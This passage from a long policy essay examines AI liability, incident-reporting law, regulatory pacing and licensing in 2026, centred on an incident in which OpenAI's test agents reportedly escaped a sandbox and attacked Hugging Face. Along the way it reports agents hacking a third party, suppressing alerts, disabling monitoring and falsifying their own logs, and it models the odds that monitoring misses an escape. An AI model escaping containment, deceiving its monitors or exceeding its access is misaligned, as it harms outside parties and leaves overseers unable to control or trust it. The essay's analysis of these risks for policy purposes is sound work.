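This penalty is trivial for OpenAI, but the court might count every misleading statement as a violation instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at only $1,250 per violation. Even so, a court order to change OpenAI's testing would probably matter more than the money. None of the penalties would go to Hugging Face, which would have to sue to recover its own losses.

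Other states have also relied on general law. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June for negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive practices over ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). On 14 October, eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe although its design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks. They did not wait for federal AI rules, as Taylor, Friedman and Matelis note in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (2026). These cases concern a product's effect on its users, so they may settle little about agents that attack third parties.

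### The FTC and the bills in Congress

The FTC, which enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, is also investigating. Duball mentions reports that its inquiry into OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate, and an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation to Reuters on 30 September. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban. It can impose a binding order and seek penalties if the company breaks it, as it did with Facebook, which agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019. An order on how OpenAI or Anthropic may test agents would be useful, but it would come after the incidents that prompted it.

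Congress has several proposals that would make suing developers easier, and none is law:

| Proposal | Who could be liable | For what |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (bill, 2025) | Developers, and in some cases the businesses that deploy their systems | Harm to consumers or businesses, including harm that reasonable care would have prevented |
| Trump America AI Act (discussion draft, March 2026) | Developers, and deployers that substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system | Negligence, strict liability and broken warranties |
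| AI Agent Accountability Act (October 2026) | Developers and operators of agents | Hacking by an agent |
| CLAIM Act (draft, October 2026) | Developers | Harm to third parties |

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, fits the Hugging Face attack best. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. A developer could therefore be liable without intending a hack, which matters here because nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in. OpenAI was measuring its agents' abilities at the time and could hardly deny knowing about them, so the dispute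 would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable.

Reports differ on whether the senators have introduced the bill. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that they had, but *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) reported a day later that they planned to. The bill had not passed by 9 November, and this Congress ends on 3 January.

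Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) describes draft legislation that a House Democrat proposed the same day. Suing is hard for third parties because an AI agent's victims often have no contract with its developer, and many American courts reject negligence claims between strangers when the only loss is financial.

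Contracts can also move the cost away from the developer. One large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Such terms put the cost on the party least able to prevent the harm, since a small firm can't retrain the model. The AI LEAD Act would bar developers from imposing unreasonable limits on their liability, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes a similar rule in the Trump America AI Act.

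Congress could also make some lawsuits harder. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would give AI firms a duty of care but override state AI laws. The effect on California's case would depend on the wording, since a law that overrode only AI-specific statutes might leave the Unfair Competition Law in force.

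### How large the penalties are

The maximum penalties for breaking the rules differ enormously. The table uses a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, about $1,270 a second.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time the company needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | 2 seconds |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 11 days |

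The EU's maximum fine for this company is $1.2 billion, as much as the maximum for 1,200 separate violations of SB 53. A fine deters only in proportion to the chance of having to pay it. If that chance is one in five, the maximum expected fine is $200,000 for a violation of SB 53 and $240 million under the EU's Act. A delay of a few days to secure a test could easily cost more than $200,000. SB 53 therefore relies mainly on publicity and companies' wish to avoid a scandal, whereas the EU's fine is large enough to affect a business decision, if the Commission is willing to impose it and the Act covers the conduct.

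### Where liability gives out

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell gave four considerations for choosing between suing after the harm and regulating before it:

1. *Knowledge.* Liability is better if the company knows more than officials do about the risk and how to reduce it.
2. *Ability to pay.* Regulation is better if the harm could exceed what the company owns.
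3. *Chance of a suit.* Regulation is better if the company might escape being sued, for example because victims can't trace the harm.
4. *Administrative cost.* Liability is usually cheaper to run, because courts act only when something has gone wrong.

Liability works well for the milder incidents at stage 3. For example, OpenAI knew far more about its sandbox than any official did, Hugging Face could identify the intruder within days, and the damage was small compared with OpenAI's wealth. At stages 1 and 2, someone else intentionally uses the model to cause harm, which makes the developer's responsibility harder to prove. This is even harder at stage 2 if several people modified an open model before the attacker used it. Damages from a stage 2 attack could also bankrupt the developer.

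A simple formula shows the effect of limited wealth. A developer expects to pay

p × min(H, W)

where p is the probability of harm, H is the size of the harm, W is the developer's wealth and "min" means the smaller of the two. Suppose p is 0.1%, H is $100 trillion and W is $1 trillion. The developer expects to pay 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, but the expected harm is 0.1% of $100 trillion, or $100 billion. Liability therefore gives it 1% of the incentive it should have.

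Now suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would halve the risk. It would prevent $50 billion of expected harm, so society should want it. But it would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $500 million, because a company can't pay more than it has, however bad the disaster. A developer that thought only about liability therefore wouldn't buy it.

A trillion dollars is also a generous estimate of what a company could pay, because its value would collapse after a catastrophe. The Californian utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing an estimated $30 billion of wildfire claims, and the trust it funded for the victims has paid only about 70% of what they were owed.

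At stage 4 the formula overstates the developer's expected payment even more. If people have permanently lost control, there may be no court to order payment and nobody to collect it, so the expected payment is zero however rich the developer is.

The formula leaves out that executives and shareholders would die in an extinction too. This gives them a strong reason to be careful with or without liability law, yet some of them are building systems that they publicly describe as possible threats to humanity. A company may also believe that if it stops, a less careful rival will take the same risk.

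### Strict liability

LaCasse reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested strict liability for serious injuries and deaths linked to AI cyber incidents, and a right for consumers to sue under the federal hacking law. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness. This suits a field where nobody has agreed what reasonable care is and the developer holds the evidence. It also gives a company a reason to consider whether to run a risky test at all, while negligence law mostly concerns how carefully the company ran it.

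The EU is moving in this direction for ordinary products. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims have to prove that the product was defective, but not that the developer was careless. But only individuals can claim, and a model still in internal testing isn't on the market, so Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive.

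Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that the AI LEAD Act would slow development by diverting developers' time and money to precautions and away from keeping America's lead in AI. Liability is meant to make developers spend somewhat more on precautions, because otherwise strangers bear the risk. The objection is stronger for vague harms. Reason notes that the bill covers emotional distress and some distortions of a person's behaviour, which could produce many expensive lawsuits about chatbots without making agents safer.

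Strict liability holds a developer responsible for harm even if it wasn't careless, but a bankrupt developer still can't pay. The AI LEAD Act could make a deployer pay in place of an insolvent developer. That would help when a faulty product causes harm, but not when an internal test does, because an internal test has no deployer.

### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a more ambitious fix in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a small harm shows that the developer risked a much larger one that nobody could ever collect compensation for. Ordinary damages for the unauthorised purchase by OpenAI's Operator agent would cover only the money spent, but *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from Americans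 for Responsible Innovation, points out that the same safeguard failure might have allowed much larger losses.

In the example above, the missing incentive is $100 billion minus $1 billion, or $99 billion. If a punishable near miss were certain to happen, a $99 billion award would supply that incentive. If the chance of a near miss were 10%, the award would have to be $990 billion, nearly everything the developer owns. At 1%, it would have to be $9.9 trillion, which the developer couldn't pay. The method therefore works best for dangers that cause frequent near misses, and fails when a catastrophe happens without one.

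American law would also have to change. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's loss will seldom be constitutional, so a victim with $5 million in losses could rarely expect more than $45 million in punitive damages. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and experts' estimates of that chance differ by orders of magnitude.

The threat of large awards might also make companies hide their near misses. California's complaint already draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its report in October that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Near-miss damages would therefore need compulsory reporting and a discount for prompt disclosure.

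### Compulsory insurance

Keith reports that panellists also discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear accidents. Each American nuclear plant has to buy private insurance, and the operators together pay for damage beyond what it covers, up to a total of about $16 billion. The law caps their liability there, and Congress has to decide what to do about any further damage.

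If a developer is worth $1 billion, an extra $16 billion of cover would raise the most that victims could collect to $17 billion, but it would make almost no difference if the developer is worth $1 trillion. A shared fund would also make companies want their rivals to be careful, since each would pay for the others' accidents. But a liability cap like the nuclear industry's would be a mistake for AI if it protected rich developers from claims they could afford to pay.

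No insurance market could cover a loss of $100 trillion. Reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, had roughly $700 billion of capital worldwide in 2025. Insurers also have little data on rare AI disasters, which makes it hard to price the risk. A premium that doesn't reflect the risk could make a developer less careful, because someone else would pay for its mistakes.

Insurance could still help by bringing in an inspector with money at stake. If the law forbade uninsured cybersecurity tests, an insurer could prevent harm by refusing coverage until the developer had isolated the tests from the internet. But the insurer would care only about losses it might have to pay, so it would have as little reason to require precautions against the largest harms as the developer has to pay for them.

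## Whether rules can change as fast as the technology

Legislators could close most of the gaps in SB 53 and the AI Act with a few pages of amendments, but the technology may have changed again by the time they agree on them. The legal scholar Gary Marchant called this the pacing problem in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). He argued that it arises because many laws assume technology will stay roughly as it was when legislators wrote them, and because legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower at revising them.

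Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, add that regulators often know less than developers do, and that a harmless system can become risky when people find a new use for it. They give ChatGPT as an example. Italy temporarily banned it over privacy concerns within months of its release in late 2022, and the EU later sped up negotiations on the AI Act to deal with such models.

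Faster legislation would solve only part of the problem. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. A technology is easy to change when it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his cases was lead in petrol. Refineries and car makers had designed their products around it by the time the health risk became a public issue. Collingridge didn't expect forecasting to improve much, so he recommended decisions whose mistakes people can notice early and reverse cheaply.

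### How wide the gap is

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce it against developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, just over 63 months later. Negotiation and adoption took about 39 of those months, and the other 24 were a transition period that legislators chose to allow. The total slightly overstates the delay, because the 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Counting from the release of ChatGPT, the delay was 44 months.

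One way to compare such delays with AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. If the horizon doubles every d months, then over m months it grows by a factor of

2^(m / d)

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at about seven months from 2019 to 2025. More recent estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), are both about four months.

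| Process | Months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, from its expanded text to taking effect | 6 | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| EU ban on "nudifier" tools, from the Grok scandal to taking effect | 11 | 3 times | 7 times |
| A two-year legislative cycle | 24 | 11 times | 64 times |
| AI Act, from proposal to enforcement against general-purpose models | 63 | 512 times | Not meaningful, because the faster rate is recent |

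Suppose a model can do one-hour tasks when a legislator introduces a bill. Two years later, the best models could do 11-hour tasks at the slower rate, or 64-hour tasks, about eight working days, at the faster one. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's January figure for the period since 2024 was 89 days, which would multiply task length by nearly 300 over the same two years, though METR later corrected some recent values downwards.

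A horizon 64 times as long doesn't make a model 64 times as dangerous. The measure comes mostly from software tasks with clear success criteria, and a 50% success rate is too low for many crimes and most jobs. The measure also leaves out a model's goals, what it has access to and how well its targets defend themselves. A model with a horizon of a few minutes could still be dangerous if it answers one question about a toxin.

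Task length is most informative about stage 3, because an agent that can work for days without help can carry out a longer plan before anyone checks on it. The table therefore gives legislators reason to check what their laws assume about AI's abilities. A law that assumes an agent can't run a four-day break-in on its own goes out of date when task length grows elevenfold, but a fraud law doesn't, because it doesn't depend on what the software can do.

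### From SB 1047 to the summer of 2026

California's legislature moves faster than most, but it still fell behind the technology. In August 2024, according to Mission Local, eight of the state's members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom about SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to assess whether a model could cause mass death or cripple infrastructure, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut the model down.

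Newsom vetoed the bill that September. PYMNTS's *California Governor Blocks AI Safety Bill, Calls for More Targeted Approach* quotes his argument that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He wanted rules that were based on evidence and could adapt.

He then asked a group of experts for advice. Ramirez (2025), in *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation*, lists their draft proposals: disclosure of risks, independent evaluation of models, protection for whistleblowers and possibly a system for reporting harmful models to the government. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* observed that these mostly matched the bill Newsom had just vetoed, but said little about legal liability. In July 2025 Wiener expanded SB 53 based on this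 advice, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. Even this milder bill met the old objection. In the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025), the Chamber of Progress, an industry association, complains that companies would have to prepare for "hypothetical risks".

The attack on Hugging Face came less than ten months later, and state officials decided that SB 53 didn't require a report. The legislature had knowingly set the threshold high. Mission Local reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the thresholds when the law passed.

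On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. It had also opposed SB 1047 in 2024. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) says OpenAI was the first major developer to request changes. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that it also asked for stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's internal controls.

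Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, cites an expert who suspects the request would also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors would find the safeguards harder to afford. That may be part of the motive, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong. A more serious weakness is that the request concerns monitoring, and a company can monitor its agents carefully without telling anyone what it finds. OpenAI's definition of a serious incident also centres on harm to third parties, so it fits the attack on Hugging Face better than the discovery on 5 July that agents had taken over OpenAI's own software store. A report at that point might still have prevented the attack.

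Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and he is probably right. The bill's final text required developers to report, within 72 hours, any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for instance because a model had acted on its own or a developer's controls had badly failed. The incident didn't have to involve injury or deception. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the incident "demonstrably increased" the risk, as it could under SB 53.

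It is much less clear whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. The shutdown clause would have made little difference, since OpenAI could switch its agents off as soon as it understood what they were doing. An auditor might have spotted the weak sandbox, but the first yearly audits were due in 2026 and might have come too late. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have put state policy "very roughly" two years ahead, which seems a fairer description of its value. Newsom's reason for the veto has not held up well, since SB 53 also relies on a compute threshold and the break-ins of 2026 involved models from the largest companies.

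Newsom is now trying to catch up on AI safety legislation before he leaves office in January. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that he said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within a month. He said in KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) that leaving it to the next administration would add "five, six months". Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that he also plans an order letting agencies begin administrative work on the bills before they pass. This would save time, and the state would lose little if the bills failed.

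The same report notes that laws passed in a special session could take effect immediately, but that the decision to call one will probably fall to Governor-elect Becerra. On the ordinary calendar, a bill signed in autumn 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, almost 18 months after the attack. By then, task length would have grown about sixfold at the slower rate and more than twentyfold at the faster one.

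### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But President Trump opposes binding safety rules and can veto any bill until January 2029.

| Hurdle | Votes needed | Republicans needed if all Democrats vote in favour |
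|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | Up to 31 |

Finding four Republican senators looks possible. Several have harshly criticised AI companies, and in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). But that vote is weak evidence that senators would override a veto, because it is easier for a senator to leave states alone than to impose a federal rule the president has rejected.

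Democrats also disagree among themselves about which AI rules to pass. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* lists disputes over licensing, liability and taxation, and predicts that many proposals will fail before the 2028 elections unless a major incident occurs.

Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the advice organisation 80,000 Hours and favours strong regulation, suggests that Congress could work around a veto by attaching AI rules to a bill the president needs, such as the annual defence bill. Lawmakers were already trying this in November with limits on chip exports. The president might still veto the bill, as Trump did with the defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode that veto.

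Committees can act faster than Congress as a whole. From January, their Democratic chairs will be able to demand documents and testimony. House Democrats have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review. The companies appear to have no legal duty to comply. A subpoena would be harder to ignore, and it doesn't need the president's signature.

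Congress could also make rules slower to change by overriding state law. In March, the White House proposed that Congress adopt a national framework displacing state rules the administration considers too burdensome, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). The administration has also tried something similar without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July the FTC sought comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The privacy group EPIC, which Butler leads, replied that the FTC has no such authority.

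Colorado replaced its AI act in May with a weaker one based on notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. Colorado politicians had wanted to revise the act for other reasons too, so it is hard to say how much the lawsuits mattered.

There is a reasonable case for one national standard, since companies would have a single set of rules and a state can't easily supervise a product sold everywhere. Representative Ro Khanna, one of the eight who wrote to Newsom, told Mission Local that he doesn't regret opposing SB 1047, saying the federal government is better placed to regulate AI. But Congress has passed no frontier safety law in the two years since. If a federal law had also blocked states from passing their own, the United States would now have no frontier law to amend.

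Lori Trahan's revised outline of the FRONTIER Act would address this with "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it is more protective than the federal one. Somebody would still have to decide which law is more protective. A state law might require reports within 48 hours but cover few kinds of incident, while the federal law allowed 72 hours and covered many. Congress could avoid years of litigation by requiring that the laws be compared provision by provision, so that the shorter deadline and the wider definition of an incident both applied.

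According to Lau and colleagues, this version has worse prospects than the original because its Republican co-author hasn't endorsed the changes. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) points out that the election doesn't cancel the executive order against state AI laws or the task force that challenges them in court. In 2027, the states will most likely keep writing most of the new rules while the federal government contests some of them.

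### Ways to change rules without a new law

A legislature can write a law so that parts of it can change without another full vote. The EU does this with delegated acts, which let the Commission amend technical details. The Parliament and member states then have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the compute threshold for models with systemic risk this way, so it could respond in well under a year if an efficient new training method made the threshold obsolete. The threshold was still at its original 10^25 FLOP in December 2026. The power is narrow. The Commission can't use it to remove the exclusion for models under test, and that exclusion caused most of the legal doubt about the summer's incidents.

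A code of practice lets a regulator and outside experts work out the details of a broad legal duty. Experts began drafting the EU's code for general-purpose models in September 2024 and finished in July 2025, ten weeks late. That is quick for a document on which nearly a thousand people and organisations could comment. The code's reporting rule for cyberattacks also covered the Hugging Face break-in a year later, while the definition in California's statute didn't. However, companies can refuse to sign the code.

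SB 53 relies on annual review. Newsom's spokesperson defended it to Mission Local as "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update three definitions: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. These don't include critical safety incident, the definition that failed in July. The department can only advise, so the legislature must still pass a bill to make any change. If task length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual reviews. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) suggests that public institutions review their own arrangements for AI every three or six months. Task length would then grow about 1.7 or 2.8 times between reviews.

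Sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it, are supposed to prevent bad rules from lasting. Their record is mixed. The US Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made most of them permanent in 2006. Laws can also expire without anyone deciding they are bad. A US law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks expired at the end of September 2025 during a budget dispute, and Congress took six weeks to revive it. An expiry date on an AI safety law would be risky for the same reason, especially if the president could veto its renewal.

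Finally, a rule can tighten automatically when something measurable happens. Xavier recommends such triggers where uncertainty is high, so that a dangerous new ability or a pattern of incidents brings in stricter controls or a suspension. Developers' own safety frameworks work this way, but developers can change them. In 2026, OpenAI applied its Critical label to Astra and added safeguards, as its framework required, while Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel biological weapons, having already dropped its promise to pause. A trigger in law would be harder to change, but legislators would have to tie it to a fact that companies can't easily dispute. "An agent has gained control of the equipment meant to contain it" is a better trigger than "a model poses severe risk", and it wouldn't become outdated as a FLOP threshold does.

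These methods would work best together. California already lets its agencies make emergency regulations, which normally expire after 180 days unless the agency readopts them. If SB 53 allowed the Office of Emergency Services to add new kinds of reportable incident this way, the office could have covered unauthorised access by AI agents within weeks of the July attack. The expiry date would limit the damage from a badly drafted regulation, while the rest of the law stayed in force. The office would have to want this power, though, and in September it was still defending the narrow definition.

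### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Governments disagree more about how much evidence they need before regulating than about whether to regulate. If they act too early, they may lock in weak or misdirected rules, but if they wait for better evidence, people may suffer serious harm. Xavier calls this the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report 2026.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known argument for caution. They expect AI to change society over decades, leaving time to learn, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve fast. They think that restricting who may build powerful models would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society fragile if one safeguard failed. They prefer policies that help in many possible futures, such as stronger defences and better information about how people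 use AI. Cato, a libertarian think tank, reaches a similar conclusion from the politics of the new Congress. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) argues that the threat of a veto favours light rules that deal with core concerns without sacrificing innovation.

The events of 2026 partly support this view. California locked in a bad rule. Legislators wrote SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident before anyone had seen a large agent incident, and the definition now also appears in New York and Illinois law, so three legislatures have to correct it. But the rule is bad because it is too weak, and industry pressure against regulating hypothetical risks pushed it in that direction. A legislature that had waited longer would have had no reporting rule.

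The argument about slow adoption has held up less well. It applies to harms that spread as hospitals, banks and offices start to use AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so the harm didn't depend on any outside organisation adopting it. Slow adoption may still protect jobs and public services, but it gives little protection against accidents inside a laboratory.

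People who want to act early say that proof of the worst dangers may itself be a catastrophe. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, told Mission Local that, as in national security, governments should plan their response before an attack comes. But this argument can justify almost any rule, including a useless one. SB 1047's supporters were right about agents escaping control, but the bill's much-discussed shutdown clause would have mattered little in July.

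*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom's experts completed in June 2025, accepted that policy should rest on evidence but argued that evidence includes more than harm that has already happened. People can predict what a nuclear weapon would do to a city without seeing one explode there, and governments can also learn from simulations, tests and the history of other industries. The report therefore recommended rules that would produce better evidence, through transparency, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reports.

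A policy of learning first seems the soundest of the three positions, but it depends on the government being able to collect evidence. SB 53 has been a poor test of the policy because it did not require outside evaluation and set the reporting threshold so high that the state learned nothing through the law about the year's most informative incident.

Even with good evidence, waiting works only if legislators can pass a law and bring it into force between the first clear warning and the catastrophe. A law passed on California's ordinary calendar will take effect almost 18 months after the Hugging Face attack, and an EU law could take several years. Such delays are usually tolerable for ordinary misuse. But nobody knows how long after the first warning a pandemic or an irreversible loss of control would come, or whether there will be a warning that everyone recognises.

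Governments can respond faster if they prepare laws before they have the votes to pass them. Wiblin expects that a worse incident would suddenly make much stronger rules possible, but that angry voters and legislators new to the subject would then be writing them, so he wants experts to draft good legislation now. A prepared bill could still pass in a panic with little scrutiny. But a bill written during the panic would probably be worse, and legislators can hold hearings on a draft years before they need it.

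Some legislators doubt that even this would be enough. On 4 September Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the Illinois law, asked the leading companies to negotiate a common pace of development and let third parties verify it. They explained that progress in AI is "likely to exceed the current speed of government action" (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026).

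## Licences, pauses and bans

Most laws let people act without prior approval and hold them responsible afterwards. At stage 4 that would be too late, so someone has to check a developer's most dangerous decisions before it carries them out.

Wrongly granting permission is also harder to correct than wrongly refusing it. A regulator can reverse a refusal after six months, with the public losing six months of benefits, but it may never be able to take back permission it has granted. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the developer, but it doesn't settle how heavy that burden should be. The mildest design would make a developer argue its case before continuing a training run, and the strictest would permanently forbid some systems.

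### A safety case before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The operator writes the case because it knows the platform best, but the regulator decides whether the case is good enough.

A law could set hold points in AI training, for example each time the compute used to train a model quadruples. At each one, the developer would test the partly trained model, submit a case for the next stage and wait for an answer. Four hold points of three days each would add 12 days to a 100-day training run.

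Suppose a developer wants to let a new model run experiments inside the company for three months. It estimates a 10% chance that the model tries to escape, a 5% chance that the sandbox fails if it does, and a 10% chance that monitoring then misses the escape. If these failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

But some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified their logs, and a model that can break out of a sandbox may be able to deceive the monitoring too. If it always could, the last factor would be 1 and the chance would rise to 1 in 200. A reviewer should therefore spend a lot of time checking whether the failures are independent. The 10% chance of an attempt is the weakest number, because nobody has a reliable way to estimate it.

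Safety cases can also become a formality. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review found that its safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been in service for decades.

Anthropic's risk report already resembles a safety case, but Anthropic decides whether to accept it. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is generally wary of new regulation, but he considers it fairly practical to require an evaluation before a company uses a model to develop its successor. He doubts the company's own assessment would be enough. He is less convinced by proposals for three to nine months of public use before a model may do internal research, because public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to research tools and training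 systems. Such a rule would also expose the public to a model to find out whether it is dangerous.

### Licences

Under a licensing system, a company may not train or release a model without the state's permission, and the state can withdraw that permission later. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would require licences for advanced models as well as ban superintelligence. Companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models and further approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence could also order a company to modify or disable a dangerous system, or disconnect it from the internet.

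Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047 in 2024, has planned his own bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. Relying on a CNBC report, Stan (2026) writes in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that under the bill a new agency would license both training and deployment. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier developer and report directly to the agency. Employees who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties.

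Current federal policy, under Executive Order 14409, rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. In early September, all G20 members endorsed principles that discourage creating new regulators specifically for AI, according to Forkast.

Supporters of licensing often point to nuclear power and aviation, where states require permission for complicated technology and employ engineers who understand it. But a regulator can rely too heavily on the company it oversees. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, which made a flight-control system more powerful late in development without properly reassessing it. Two crashes killed 346 people. An AI licence should therefore lapse when the developer substantially changes the model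 or gives it new access.

The comparison with aviation is weaker on proof. American rules require failures that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", usually taken to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can't test this by flying, so they calculate it from the failure rates of parts and from well-understood physics. An AI developer who relied on testing alone would need about three million training runs without a catastrophe to show, with 95% confidence, that the risk per run was below one in a million. The alternative is to understand the model well enough to predict what it will do, and researchers can't yet do this.

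Unlike a reactor, an AI model may also behave differently when it is being inspected, and people can copy it. A regulator who revokes a reactor's licence knows where the reactor is. The state can find a large data centre more easily than every copy of a stolen model, so for AI the licence to train matters more than the licence to release.

### Pauses with a condition for ending them

Several proposals would slow or stop development until some condition is met. Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for a global slowdown, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. The news agency ANI listed his three steps as outside evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI promised to match it. Neither promise requires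 a company to slow its training. Amodei's later plan of 30 November is much closer to a licence because it would let regulators block training.

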